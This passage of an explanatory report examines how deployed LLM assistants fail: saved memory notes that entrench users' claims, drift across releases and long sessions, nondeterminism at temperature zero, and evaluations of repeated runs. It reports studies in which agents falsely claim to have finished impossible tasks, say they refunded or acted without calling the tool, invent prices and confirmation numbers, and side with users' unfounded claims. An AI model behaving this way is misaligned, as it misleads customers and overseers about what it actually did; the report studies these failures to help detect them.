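Mao and colleagues call it a downstream failure when later answers still rely on the claim. The average failure rate was 68.1% when the agent had saved the claim and 35.6% when it had not. The second figure shows that a model can take the user's side for reasons unrelated to memory, for example because it finds the same opinion plausible. The difference of 32.5 percentage points doesn't exactly measure the effect of saving the claim, because the agents chose what to save and may readily save claims they also readily believe. Comparing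 runs of the same task reduces this problem, and the difference was still 28.4 points.

The wording of the agent's notes made the problem worse. In 38.8% of the annotated runs, the agent saved the claim with more authority than the user had given it, as a stable preference, a background fact or a standard procedure. In 25.0%, the note didn't record who had made the claim. The agent's later answers agreed with the claim most often when the note had overstated its authority.

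This seems to conflict with the arithmetic experiment, in which models readily rejected false statements from memory. But that experiment's prompt told the model to look for errors, and the model could check the statement with a calculation. Nothing in the decluttering request suggests that the note needs checking. In addition, many of the benchmark's claims are opinions. Half the tasks concern social dilemmas and use the top comment on an online advice forum as the standard of correctness, so some "failures" are disagreements about advice rather than false statements of fact.

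Both the model and the system affected the results. Under Hermes-Agent, the failure rate fell from 70.8% with GPT-5.5 to 15.2% with the newer GPT-6-Sol. With the same GLM-5.1 model, it was 69.6% under Hermes-Agent and 20.7% under OpenClaw. With MiniMax-M2.7 the order reversed, at 37.5% under Hermes-Agent and 76.2% under OpenClaw, so neither system is safer with every model. For the newest models in four families, the failure rate was 16.8% without a saved claim and 40.8% with one.

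Mao and colleagues also tried repairs with one model, MiniMax-M3. On follow-up questions in the same subject area under Hermes-Agent, the failure rates were:

| Repair | Failure rate |
|---|---|
| None | 36.3% |
| The user takes the claim back in conversation | 33.6% |
| The user asks the agent to correct or delete the note | 30.3% |
| The agent treats every saved note as unverified | 27.8% |

Treating every note as unverified worked best, but it would also apply to notes that are correct, such as a customer's real allergy.

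In a separate experiment, a strong instruction not to save such claims reduced failures across all tasks from 35.3% to 29.3%, about the level of runs in which the agent had saved nothing. But the share of runs with a saved claim fell only from 22.8% to 14.2%. Based on the published rates, that drop alone should have reduced failures by about 2 percentage points instead of 6. The instruction probably also made the model more sceptical of the claim during the conversation, so a rule about memory can work partly by changing how the model responds.

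The safest approach for the shop is to record a claim's source, and whether anyone has checked it, when saving the claim. A note that reads "Customer said on 3 March that refunds are available for 90 days; not checked" would let a later rule rank the claim below the shop's policy page. If the note reads only "Refund period: 90 days", the conflict policy has no basis for treating the claim differently from a fact.

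### Missing files that go unmentioned

A system can also mislead people by not disclosing that it never received its source. Hetzscholdt's essay lists several reasons a model might not receive the full text of an attached document: the upload fails, the PDF is a scanned image without a text layer, or the software cuts the file off at a token limit. If nothing reports the problem, the model may fill the gap using the question, the file name and its general knowledge. The essay also cites an outside test in which GPT-5.5 falsely reported finishing an impossible coding task in 29% of samples.

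The statement "I checked all five files" is false if one file was missing, and it is a hallucination under the definition that Liu and colleagues propose. If the report instead gives results from four files without mentioning the fifth, every sentence may be true, and a benchmark that scores only the claims in the output would find no error. The user may still believe that all five files were checked.

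The improvement from o3 to GPT-5 on missing images suggests that developers can train a model to report when an image is missing, but a harness doesn't have to rely on the model's report. When a tool can't open a file, it usually returns an error, which the harness can show directly to the user.

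## Drift between releases, in deployment and within a conversation

A support assistant might ask a manager to approve refunds on Monday but have stopped asking by Friday. The provider may have released a new version of the model, changed the software that runs it, or changed nothing while the conversation grew to hundreds of messages. People would call the result drift in all three cases, but different parts of the system stay fixed in each.

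| Where drift occurs | What changes | What stays fixed in a clean comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Between releases | The weights, and sometimes the recommended settings | The questions, prompts and harness |
| In deployment | Serving software, default settings, routing or the harness | The weights, and usually the name on the screen |
| Within a conversation | The context | The weights, settings and software |

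### Between releases

The best-known study of drift between releases, *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023), compared the March and June versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. In one test, the models were told to think step by step and say whether each of 500 numbers, such as 17077, was prime. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 97.6% to 2.4%, while GPT-3.5's rose from 7.4% to 86.8%. Many readers took the GPT-4 result as proof that ChatGPT was getting worse.

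Narayanan and Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, pointed out in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* (2023) that all 500 numbers in the study were prime, so a model would have scored 100% by always answering "prime" and zero by always answering "not prime". They also tested composite numbers and found that the June version of GPT-4 called almost every number composite. They argued that the study had measured a change in behaviour, not a loss of ability.

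Chen, Zaharia and Zou later added 500 composite numbers. On the balanced set, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 84% in the March version to 51% in the June version, and a model that always gives the same answer would get 50%. The June version was close to useless on this prompt, but the March version had done clearly better than a fixed guess, so the objection does not explain the whole drop. Accuracy fell partly because the June version was less likely to reason step by step when told to. It may still have been able to do the task with a different prompt.

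Their programming test had a similar problem. The share of GPT-4's programs that ran exactly as submitted fell from 52% to 10%, largely because the June version put formatting marks around its code. A product that passed replies straight to another program would have broken in June, but a line in the harness to strip the marks would have fixed it.

Drift of this kind can also be an improvement, as more recent releases show. In September 2026 OpenAI replaced GPT-6 Sol after a week. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6.1 Sol replaces GPT-6 Sol* (2026) reports that the new version gained 12 points on Terminal-Bench 4.0 and 5 on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions. On the recall benchmark AA-Omniscience, its accuracy rose by 8 points and its hallucination rate fell from 60% to 54%. It also used about 10 to 30% more output tokens, so a shop with a tight token limit could find more replies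 cut off after upgrading, despite the better results.

A version's name is not always enough to identify it. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), published in July, introduces three models called Sol, Terra and Luna. OpenAI later updated GPT-5.6 Sol for everyday conversations in ChatGPT, but kept the existing version in Work and Codex. The name "GPT-5.6 Sol" could then refer to either version, depending on the product. OpenAI describes the new version as optimized for everyday chats, but does not specify in that description how far its weights differ from the old one's.

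### Complaints about deployed models in 2026

A change of settings can have as large an effect as a new release. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes running GPT-5.6 Sol on a set of puzzle games with two harnesses, the official one and OpenAI's own, which kept the model's earlier reasoning and turned on compaction. On one game, no leading model had got past the first level with the official harness, but GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels with OpenAI's. If a provider turned such settings off in a live product, users could reasonably conclude that it had swapped the model.

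Providers also have a financial reason to keep changing the software. OpenAI's *How GPT‑5.6 fuses frontier intelligence with frontier efficiency* (2026) describes optimizations at every major layer, including the models and the software that runs them. This is not evidence of lower quality, but it means "the same model" can run on different software from one month to the next.

OpenAI has acknowledged some declines. On 15 May 2026 it began investigating reports of GPT-5.5 "performing worse for some users". It applied a mitigation within nine hours and declared the problem resolved on 17 May, according to its status messages, copied in Pingoru's *GPT5.5 Performance Degradation* (2026). The messages give no cause. Reddit users' complaints about GPT-5.5 included slower reasoning, according to aiscroll's *GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7*.

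In July, after the launch of GPT-5.6 Sol, some users complained that the highest reasoning mode used up their allowance too fast. Thibault Sottiaux of OpenAI admitted that "we didn't get everything quite right", The Decoder reported. OpenAI had made the settings that used the most allowance too easy to select and had not clearly explained how they affected usage limits. The company confirmed a problem with the settings and how it presented them, but not a decline in the model.

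Other users suspected that OpenAI was giving them a weaker model. In *5.6 pro model has been automatically downgraded*, a thread on OpenAI's community forum, a participant mentions a technical field that read "gpt-5.5-mini" although the user had chosen 5.6 Pro. An unsigned reply that refers to "our team" says that account activity may temporarily limit access to some models, even with a paid subscription. This makes the complaint more plausible, but it does not show how many people received another model or when.

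In August, Terra, the cheaper GPT-5.6 model, intermittently returned incomplete or malformed answers to some customers for about 11 hours, according to IsDown's *Unexpected GPT-5.6 Terra responses* (2026). The incident affected both ChatGPT and the API, so the cause was more likely in something they share than in the chat product alone.

**GPT-6 Astra, September.** Within days of the release, praise gave way to complaints about what Chinese users call "lowered intelligence". *OpenAI着手修复GPT-6 Astra降智问题* (2026), an article on the Chinese technology site 快科技, describes users in China who believed that OpenAI was routing them to low-end models. It gives a shortage of computing power or a deliberate restriction as possible reasons. The headline says that OpenAI has started on a repair, but the article quotes no statement from the company. Its evidence of a repair is a new version of the ChatGPT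 and Codex software, released on 15 September, which some users said had helped a little. If they were right, at least part of the problem was outside the model's weights, but these are users' impressions, with no measurements from before and after the update.

OpenAI posted two separate notices about degraded GPT-6.1 Sol performance in October. The 13 October notice, copied in Pingoru's *Degraded performance in GPT-6.1 Sol Work mode* (2026), listed Work and several forms of Codex. The 27 October notice, OpenAI's *6.1 Sol Degraded Model Performance* (2026), listed three ways of reaching models through the API. Its first message described "a potential issue" and gave no cause. "Degraded performance" is also a standard category on status pages, where it can mean slow or failed requests. Although the notices are good evidence that OpenAI saw something worth investigating, they do little to show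 that GPT-6.1 Sol gave worse answers.

### A control for deployed products

People who compare today's answers with their memory of last month's usually change the question, the length of the conversation and some settings at the same time. The shop could avoid this by starting its own record before anything goes wrong:

1. It writes 200 refund questions with known answers and keeps them fixed.
2. It sends them through the API to a pinned version, meaning a dated release that the provider has undertaken not to update, with the same prompt and settings each time.
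3. It asks each question several times.
4. On the same day, it puts the same questions to the finished product.

The repetitions matter because small differences can arise by chance. Suppose the model normally answers 80% of questions correctly. With 200 answers per test, the standard error of the difference between two tests can be as high as √(2 × 0.8 × 0.2 / 200), or 4 percentage points, so a drop of less than about 8 points could be noise. If the shop asks every question ten times, that threshold falls to about 2.5 points.

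| Pinned version through the API | Product | Where to look first |
|---|---|---|
| Steady | Worse | The product's harness, default settings or routing |
| Worse | Worse | The serving software they share |
| Worse | Steady | The software or settings used only by the API |
| Steady | Steady | Changes in what customers ask, or a fault that affects only some accounts |

A pinned version fixes the weights, but not the machines and software that run them. Anthropic's three serving bugs in 2025 could have lowered the score of a pinned model. The last row includes a change in the inputs, a problem engineers knew long before chatbots. After Christmas, for example, the shop will receive more questions about gifts without receipts, and its assistant may do worse even though no part of it has changed.

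A participant in the *5.6 pro model has been automatically downgraded* thread suggests running the same benchmark in Codex twice, once on a subscription and once through the pay-per-token API. This is a sensible design because both runs use the same harness. The participant goes too far in saying that a difference would confirm a swapped model, since the two routes may also differ in settings or serving software.

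快科技 describes another check, a web page that tries to identify which model is answering. The user gives the model three random challenges and pastes the answers into the page. Models tend to produce recognizable patterns when asked for random numbers, so the page compares the answers with those of known GPT models. This test might expose a swapped model, but it could miss a lower reasoning effort or a bad system prompt on the same model. The article gives no error rate.

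### Two measures of drift within a conversation

When only the context changes, researchers need something to compare the later answers with. Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025), in *Drift No More?*, use a reference model that keeps to the user's goal. At each turn they compare the two models' probabilities for the next token with the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

D = Σ p(x) · ln(p(x) / q(x))

where p(x) is the tested model's probability for token x and q(x) is the reference model's. Suppose that, after a refund request, the reference gives 90% to a token that begins a request for approval and 10% to one that begins a promise to pay. If the tested model gives 60% and 40%, the divergence is 0.6 · ln(0.6/0.9) + 0.4 · ln(0.4/0.1), or about 0.31. It would be zero if the probabilities agreed.

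Dongre and colleagues treat drift as a quantity that varies randomly and is pulled towards a stable level. In an invented example, the stable level is 0.2 and each turn closes half the remaining distance. Starting from zero, drift rises to 0.1, 0.15 and 0.175, then levels off near 0.2. If a reminder also subtracts 0.05 at every turn, the stable level falls to 0.1.

They tested this description on long rewriting tasks and on simulated customer-service conversations, with several open models playing the customer. Drift settled at stable levels instead of growing without limit, and reminders lowered it, so a long conversation does not necessarily make a model steadily worse. Stable drift can still mean poor quality, as when an assistant skips approval for one refund in five all week. Two different models will also disagree somewhat even on the first turn, so part of the stable level may be an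 ordinary difference between them.

The measure also requires the probabilities of both models, which commercial services rarely provide in full. Luo and Laban (2026), in *SPASM*, use one that needs only text. Before a conversation they ask a model playing a client about its concerns, emotions and motives. They repeat the questions during the conversation, convert each answer to an embedding (a list of numbers that represents its meaning), and calculate

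drift = 1 − cos(E(A₀), E(Aₜ))

where A₀ is the answer before the conversation, Aₜ is the answer at turn t, and E turns an answer into its embedding. The result is 0 if the two embeddings point in the same direction and 1 if they are at right angles.

The difficulty is deciding what should have stayed the same. A client who begins a counselling session anxious and ends it calm will produce a high drift score, even if the conversation went well. Embeddings can also place "I still want a refund" close to "I no longer want a refund", because the sentences share a subject and most of their words. Drift scores can help locate possible problems, but somebody has to read the answers to confirm them.

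Luo and Laban used it to test a change in the harness. When two models converse using an ordinary transcript, they can mix up which lines are their own, and one may begin to echo the other. Luo and Laban's method stores each line with its actual speaker, then relabels the history for each model as "self" and "partner" without changing the words or their order. They tested it with 50 invented clients and three conversations per client. They kept the models and role descriptions the same and set the temperature to zero.

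Drift was lower with the relabelled history on all three models (GPT-4o-mini, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Qwen-Plus). The largest reduction, about three quarters of a standard deviation, was in GPT-4o-mini's answers about emotions. Human checkers found no echoing left. Changing how the harness presents the history was therefore enough to clearly reduce this kind of drift. However, the conversations had at most 20 messages, far fewer than the shop's.

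### Long coding sessions

Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026) studied much longer histories in *CONTEXTECHO*, first released in May. They collected 57 real sessions with the coding agents Claude Code and Codex CLI from 29 volunteers. The longest had 2,484 user messages. They compared 23 models from ten organizations using another session, which had 1,242 user messages and 9,643 agent steps.

At 12 points in the session, they copied the context, asked the model an unrelated question in the copy, and discarded the copy, so the questions could not influence the session or each other. For comparison, they also gave each model meaningless filler text with the same length and pattern of turns. A typical question was which programming language the model liked best. After the filler, a model might reply that it had no preferences, while after the coding session the same model might choose Python and praise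 it.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 graded the answers from 0 to 3 by how closely they kept to an assistant's usual manner. The drift gap is the average grade with filler minus the average grade with the real session. The gap was at least 0.30 for 17 of the 23 models on the five coding questions.

| Model | Drift gap |
|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6, tested at one point only | 1.00 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.83 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | Indistinguishable from 0 |
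| Command R7B | −0.15 |

Neither a model's developer nor its use of step-by-step reasoning predicted the gap. Newer models did not all drift less. In a September 2026 extension, Claude Opus 5 had a gap of 1.20, GPT-6's gap was close to zero and Claude Fable 5.1's was in between.

The shift was mostly in tone and expressed preferences. Answers to factual control questions hardly changed, and the models still described themselves as AI assistants. A liking for Python is harmless in itself, but the real session also affected replies when Ding and colleagues asked for a single command with no introduction or formatting. Four Anthropic models often broke that rule. Several models from other companies kept to the format but wrote far more than they did after the filler, at least ten times as much in the strongest cases. A program that expects one short command could fail on either kind of reply.

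When the models could use tools and continue the task, they filled in the details of the next tool call more accurately with the real history than with an unrelated session of the same length. The gain nearly disappeared when the history concerned a different task, so it probably came from file names and error messages in the context. When the researchers counted missing and unreadable calls as failures, the gain was smaller and remained statistically significant for only one of three models. Clearing the history to restore an assistant's tone could therefore remove information it needs.

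Compaction made little difference. Across 169 compactions in the full collection, the average gap changed by 0.03 points, too little to count as either a reset or a worsening under the researchers' preset limits. Drift was already present a tenth of the way through a session and declined slightly after that. This result, like the stable levels that Dongre and colleagues found, fits poorly with the common view that drift builds up over a long session.

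Ding and colleagues then inserted a short exchange of about 78 tokens before the question, which reminded the model that it was an AI assistant and demonstrated a reply in the required format. Nearly every model returned almost to the top grade, and the replies to the command test became shorter and more compliant. But the reminder states that the model has no aesthetic preferences, and several of the questions ask about preferences, so part of the recovery is the model following a new instruction. On four other format tests, an exchange of the same structure without the reminder about being an assistant worked just as well, so the repair, though useful, does not seem to act on drift in particular.

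The size of the effect also depends on the grader. For Claude Sonnet 5, the average gap across all 57 sessions was only 0.165. When five models graded answers, even the sign of the average gap varied by grader. The ranking of the tested models was more consistent, with Haiku and GPT-5.5 drifting more than Sonnet 5 and Opus 4.8. That ranking is more reliable than any single gap, as are the measurements of format and length, which involve no grader.

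The comparison of the 23 models is also limited because they all received a transcript that Claude had written, so most of them were continuing another model's work. A GPT model might have picked up some of Claude's manner, which is different from drifting during its own session. The larger collection includes 25 Codex sessions, and Claude Code histories caused about twice as much drift as Codex histories in the same model. Nobody has yet tested all 23 models on sessions they produced themselves.

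Different models behaved differently on an identical transcript, which supports the view that the fault lies in the model. But inserting the exchange, and relabelling the speakers in *SPASM*, restored the behaviour without changing the weights, which supports the view that the fault lies in the system's design. Both views can be right if training determines how easily a model picks up the tone of its context and the harness determines that tone.

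The shop can test its own assistant the same way, by copying the context from Monday, Wednesday and Friday, submitting an identical refund request in each copy, and counting how often the assistant asks for approval in ten tries. If the rate falls from day to day, the shop can repeat Friday's test with the earlier messages replaced by filler, and then with another model. It should also check that Friday's context still contains the approval rule.

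## Inconsistent answers to the same question

A shop's support assistant offered 80 euros for a dented coffee machine on Monday and 60 euros on Thursday. Perhaps neither the model's training nor the shop's instructions strongly favour one amount. Or perhaps nobody controlled the system's sources of variation, and it drew the amount at random, did its arithmetic slightly differently or gave the model different text on the two days.

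People use "inconsistency" for several kinds of disagreement:

| What disagrees | Example |
|---|---|
| Answers to an identical request | The same context produces 80 euros in one run and 60 in the next |
| Answers to reworded requests | "What do I get for the dent?" produces 80 euros, "How much will you refund for the dent?" produces 60 |
| What an agent observes, says and does | The assistant reads that the limit is 60 euros, promises 80 and pays out nothing |

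An assistant can also contradict its own earlier messages, but by then the context has changed, which makes that a problem of keeping commitments.

Variation is often harmless. A shop that asks for five slogans wants five different ones. If the assistant promises two customers 80 euros in different words, it treats them alike, although a program that extracts the amount from the text may fail on one of the replies. Variation is harmful when it changes something people rely on, such as the amount or whether the assistant asks the manager first.

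### Random draws

The most familiar source of variation is deliberate random sampling. In the earlier "Refunds usually take" example, where "five" had a probability of 50%, two identical requests would get the same next word 36% of the time (0.5² + 0.3² + 0.15² + 0.03² + 0.02²). At a temperature of 0.5, the words would match about 54% of the time, and at zero they should always match.

This case supports both sides of the dispute. The serving software picks the answer at random, but it uses the model's probabilities, and the random choice would hardly matter if the model had given "five" a probability of 99.9%. Setting the temperature to zero removes the variation, but the model still gives "five" a probability of only 50%. Identical answers are therefore weak evidence that a model has good grounds for them.

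### Variation at temperature zero

Answers can vary even when the software always takes the most probable token. In *Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM Settings* (2024), Atil, Aykent and colleagues gave five models eight sets of multiple-choice questions, ten times each. They set the temperature to zero and fixed the seed, the number that determines the sequence of random draws. On some sets, a model's accuracy still differed by 5 to 15 percentage points between its best and worst runs.

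The table shows some of their results when the prompt included a few solved examples. All figures are shares of the questions.

| Model and task | Same text in all ten runs | Same answer in all ten runs | Right at least once | Right all ten times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, humorous names | 0% | 95.2% | 93.2% | 88.4% |
| GPT-4o, college mathematics | 0% | 50.0% | 88.0% | 44.0% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, college mathematics | 76.0% | 89.0% | 39.0% | 34.0% |
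| Mixtral-8x7B, college mathematics | 0% | 7.0% | 75.0% | 3.0% |

On the questions about humorous names, GPT-4o never produced the same text all ten times but nearly always chose the same option, so most of that variation was harmless. In mathematics, it changed its choice on half the questions. GPT-3.5 Turbo answered the mathematics questions much more consistently but much less accurately, with a median accuracy of 38%.

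Atil and colleagues could only speculate about why the answers varied, because other companies ran the models. But when they ran Llama-3-8B on their own machines without the usual speed optimizations, the results were the same every time. This suggested that the variation came from how providers serve models.

### Why other customers' requests matter

Computers store most of the numbers in a neural network with a limited number of digits and round after each addition, so the order of the additions can affect the total. Suppose a computer keeps only three digits and adds 1,000, 4 and 4. If it starts with 1,000 + 4, it rounds 1,004 to 1,000, and adding the second 4 gives 1,000 again. If it starts with 4 + 4, it gets 8, and then rounds 1,008 to 1,010.

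A provider's servers process many customers' requests together in a batch because this is faster. The programs that do the arithmetic on the chip, called kernels, adapt to the size of the batch. In a large batch, each of the chip's processing cores can compute a whole sum, but in a small batch this would leave some cores idle, so a kernel may split each sum among several cores and then combine the partial totals. Splitting the sums changes the order of the additions, which changes the rounding.

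The effect on the probabilities is tiny and usually doesn't change which token is most likely. But if the top two tokens are almost equally likely, it can reverse their order. The different token then becomes part of the context for everything after it, and the texts can diverge.

Engineers often blamed a different mechanism, in which the cores finish in an unpredictable order and the chip adds their results as they arrive. Thinking Machines found that this hardly applies to language models. Running a model normally involves no additions of that kind, and repeating the same matrix multiplication 1,000 times on one chip gave identical results. A server that received exactly the same set of requests would return the same answers, but the shop cannot control how many other people are using the service when its request arrives.

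Thinking Machines sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to a large Qwen3 model 1,000 times at temperature zero. The model produced 80 different responses, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. The first difference was in the physicist's birthplace, which 992 responses gave as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". Both are correct.

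Batch-invariant kernels fix this by adding the numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. With them, all 1,000 texts were identical.

### The cost of repeatable answers in 2026

Batch-invariant kernels were slow at first. In another test by Thinking Machines, a server took 26 seconds to write 1,000 short texts with ordinary software, 55 seconds with the first batch-invariant version and 42 seconds after an improvement. *LLM-42* (January 2026) describes a worse problem on shared servers, where if one request out of eleven needed a repeatable answer, the whole batch had to use the slower kernels and output fell by 56%. The paper suggests this may be why providers mostly reserved the method for "debugging and verification".

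During 2026, engineers reduced the slowdown caused by making results consistent. *DeepSeek-V4* (June 2026) describes batch-invariant kernels for both training and serving, with a negligible loss of speed when the model generates text. *CoRun* (August 2026) uses a simpler method, which pads batches to keep their shape constant. Most ordinary kernels give a request the same result wherever it sits in the batch, provided the batch keeps the same shape, so padding can replace many of the special kernels.

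Fixing the order of addition within each kernel is not enough to make answers consistent, because the serving software's choice of kernel also depends on the batch. *Detent* (November 2026) closes this gap and reports nearly normal speed. Automatically written kernels could reintroduce the problem, so *God Does Not Play Dice* (2026) accepts kernels optimized by language models only if they are batch-invariant.

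By late 2026, variation at temperature zero is therefore largely an engineering choice. A company that runs its own model can make that choice, but the shop rents its model, so the provider decides.

### Bias, variance and incoherence

Repeatable arithmetic also makes mistakes repeatable. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, separate consistent mistakes from erratic ones with a standard formula from statistics:

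error = bias² + variance

Bias measures how far a model's average answer is from the correct one, and variance measures how much its individual answers scatter around that average. Incoherence is the share of the error that comes from variance:

incoherence = variance / error

Suppose two models answer ten multiple-choice questions about the shop's refund rules, each with four options. Model A always gets the same four questions right and always chooses the same wrong option on each of the other six. On every question, Model B chooses the right option 40% of the time and each wrong option 20% of the time. Both models are wrong 60% of the time.

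The calculation represents each answer as four numbers, with a 1 for the chosen option and 0 for the rest. If the first option is right, the correct answer is (1, 0, 0, 0) and Model B's average answer is (0.4, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2). Its squared bias is 0.6² + 3 × 0.2² = 0.48. The average squared distance between its individual answers and its average answer is 0.72.

| | Bias² | Variance | Error | Incoherence |
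|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 1.2 | 0 | 1.2 | 0% |
| Model B | 0.48 | 0.72 | 1.2 | 60% |

The two models need different fixes. If the harness asks Model B each question many times and takes the most common answer, that answer will nearly always be right. This does not help Model A, which needs the missing information or different training. A model that never chose the right option but chose evenly among the three wrong ones would have an incoherence of only 33%, because it would consistently avoid the right answer.

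This example uses the Brier score, one of three measures of error in the study. The main results for multiple choice use a logarithmic measure, but all three gave similar patterns.

Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 models on science and general knowledge questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety. They collected at least 30 answers per question. For the science and general knowledge questions, they combined ten different sets of examples in the prompt with three random draws each. They found the following:

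- **Reasoning length.** Incoherence rose with the length of the reasoning or the number of actions in every setting. Even on the same science question, answers with longer than usual reasoning were more incoherent, although about equally accurate.
- **Difficulty and size.** Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors overall. On easy questions their errors also became less incoherent, but on the hardest ones incoherence stayed level or rose, in a noisy trend.
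- **Repetition.** Averaging several of o4-mini's answers reduced variance in proportion to their number and left bias unchanged.

The study quickly drew criticism on the forum LessWrong, mostly because it used these results to predict the failures of much more capable AI. RobertM, in *Anthropic's hot mess paper overstates its case* (2026), objected that coherence had stayed the same or improved with model size in most of the experiments. RobertM added that a nearly perfect model can score as highly incoherent if its few remaining errors are random, while a broken model that always gives the same answer scores as perfectly coherent. Another participant noted that random play is sometimes the best strategy in a game, so variation need not be a defect.

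In their replies, the researchers conceded that the term "coherence" had caused confusion, and their revised paper uses "error-incoherence". They also accepted that the relationship with model size is complicated, but defended the result on task length as "extremely robust". *Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* accepts the correlation but explains it differently. On some questions, a long chain of reasoning may justify more of the options than a short one, which would be a property of the question rather than the model.

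Another limitation is that the study's variance combines the effect of the software's random draws with the effect of changing the examples, which tests the model's sensitivity to its context. The shop therefore cannot tell from a high figure which of the two to control.

### Scoring repeated runs

A single success rate doesn't show how reliably a product works across repeated attempts. If an assistant succeeds 80% of the time and its runs are independent, the probability that five runs all succeed (Pass^5) is 0.8⁵, or 33%. The probability that at least one succeeds (Pass@5) is 1 − 0.2⁵, or 99.97%. Pass@5 suits a programmer who can test five attempts and keep the best, but not a customer waiting for a refund, who gets only one attempt.

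Kirmayr, Stappen and André (2026), in *CAR-bench*, apply both measures to voice assistants in cars. The assistant has 58 tools and 19 rules to follow, and another language model plays the driver. In 100 ordinary tasks the assistant has to carry out a request. In another 90, a necessary tool or piece of information is missing and it has to admit this. The remaining 50 are ambiguous, and it has to look up the missing detail or ask the driver. With three runs per task, the published scores give the following shares:

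| Model and task type | Solved every time | Solved once or twice | Never solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, ordinary | 80% | 13% | 7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, something missing | 48% | 23% | 29% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, ambiguous | 46% | 22% | 32% |
| GPT-5, ordinary | 66% | 22% | 12% |
| GPT-5, something missing | 60% | 22% | 18% |
| GPT-5, ambiguous | 36% | 32% | 32% |

GPT-5's success rate on ambiguous tasks was 46% for a single run. If it had a 46% chance on every task, it would have solved only about 10% of them every time and 84% at least once. It actually solved 36% every time and 68% at least once, so its results varied less between runs than the average suggests. It failed about a third of the tasks every time and was inconsistent on the remaining third.

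Some of the inconsistency was in following rules that were in the context every time. For example, GPT-5 checked the weather before opening the sunroof in some runs but not in others. The system also varied, so this inconsistency may not come from the model alone. The providers fixed the temperature at 1 for GPT-5 and Claude in thinking mode, and the simulated driver sometimes made mistakes. In a separate check with five runs per task, the driver's mistakes alone lowered GPT-5's Pass^5 by 6 to 9 percentage points, depending on the task type.

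Gemini 2.5 Flash is a better comparison because Kirmayr and colleagues set the temperature to zero wherever the provider allowed it. It solved 22% of the ambiguous tasks every time, both with and without thinking. The share it solved only once or twice rose from 12% without thinking to 30% with it, so thinking helped on some tasks but not reliably. *The Hot Mess of AI* similarly found that longer reasoning went with more erratic errors. However, there were only 50 ambiguous tasks, so the increase amounts to nine.

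### When words and actions disagree

An agent can pass a test every time and still tell the customer something false. Most tests of customer-service agents check only whether the database is correct at the end. Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026), in *Beyond Task Completion*, propose procedure-aware evaluation, which also compares different parts of the same run:

- Do the agent's statements match the data it retrieved?
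- Do its statements about the rules match the actual rules?
- Do its actions comply with the rules?
- Did it do what it said it did?

They also check whether the agent respected the customer's wishes and answered direct questions. A run that reaches the right result but fails any of these six checks is a "corrupt success".

Cao and colleagues tested three models on simulated customer service tasks for an online shop and an airline, running each task four times. Between 27% and 78% of the successes were corrupt, depending on the model and the business. The table shows the share of tasks each model solved in all four runs, before and after excluding corrupt successes.

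| Model | Shop, before | Shop, after | Airline, before | Airline, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 58% | 24% | 44% | 18% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 31% | 4% | 28% | 6% |
| Mistral-Large-3 | 46% | 3% | 18% | 2% |

Most of the violations involved rules or data. Clear mismatches between what a model said and what it did were rarer, and GPT-5 avoided them in 99% of the shop runs and 93% of the airline runs. When it failed, it often agreed to an action the customer had confirmed but never called the tool. Mistral-Large-3 sometimes invented prices and confirmation numbers.

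GPT-5 also judged the runs, including its own. People who checked 131 corrupt successes from the airline tests agreed with its judgments in about 94% of cases. The scoring is strict, since a minor misstatement disqualifies a run just as an unauthorized refund does. The test itself also caused some problems. The simulated customer occasionally confirmed an action and ended the conversation in the same message, so the agent had no chance to carry it out.

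The shop can catch this kind of inconsistency in a single run. Before the harness sends "I have refunded 80 euros", it can check whether the refund tool reported a payment of that amount. If the model never called the tool, the fault probably lies in the model. If the call failed and the harness didn't pass on the error, the fault lies in the system.

### Fixing the draw and the arithmetic

To find out why the assistant offered two different amounts, the shop can remove the sources of variation one at a time. This works best if the shop or its provider can run the model under controlled conditions. The same controls help when engineers rerun a failure with one part changed.

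1. Save the full context from Monday, including the retrieved pages and customer notes.
2. Run it 20 times with the product's normal settings.
3. Run it 20 times at temperature zero, with a fixed seed, the same hardware and software, and batch-invariant kernels. The answers should now be identical. If they aren't, something in the system is still changing.
4. Keep all of this fixed and reword only the customer's question, in ten ways that mean the same.

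A fixed seed is not enough for the last step. Rewording the question can change the length of the reply, so the software may reach the amount at a different point in the sequence of random numbers. Setting the temperature to zero avoids this. The retrieved pages must also stay the same, because new wording can bring up different search results.

| Normal settings | Draw and arithmetic fixed | Question reworded | Likely explanation |
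|---|---|---|---|
| 80 and 60 | Always 80 | Always 80 | Random draws or rounding |
| 80 and 60 | Always 80 | 80 and 60 | The model has no firm preference, and the wording can tip it |
| Always 80 | Always 80 | Always 80 | Thursday's context was different |

At temperature zero, a small change in probability can switch the answer completely, for example when one wording gives 80 euros a probability of 51% and another gives it 49%. Where the provider reports probabilities, the shop should compare them as well as the answers.

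With an ordinary rented model, the shop can't control how the arithmetic is rounded, but it can ask each of the ten versions of the question 20 times. If every version produces 80 euros in about 14 of the 20 runs, the wording makes little difference and the variation comes from random sampling or rounding. If one version produces 80 euros 19 times and another only four, the wording matters. In either case, adding a page to the context that states what the shop pays for a dent should help, because it makes the model more likely to choose one amount.

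## Decisions forgotten, and decisions known but not followed

If Monday's context always produces an offer of 80 euros, something must have happened to that offer before Thursday. Mishra would probably say that the system lost it and needs a proper record of its commitments. But a record would not have helped with the approval rule if the harness was already sending that rule with every call. People therefore disagree about how many broken commitments a better memory would prevent.

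### Six links between a decision and a later reply

An earlier decision affects a later reply only if six things happen. The table uses Monday's offer as an example.

| Link | What has to happen | Evidence of a break here |
|---|---|---|
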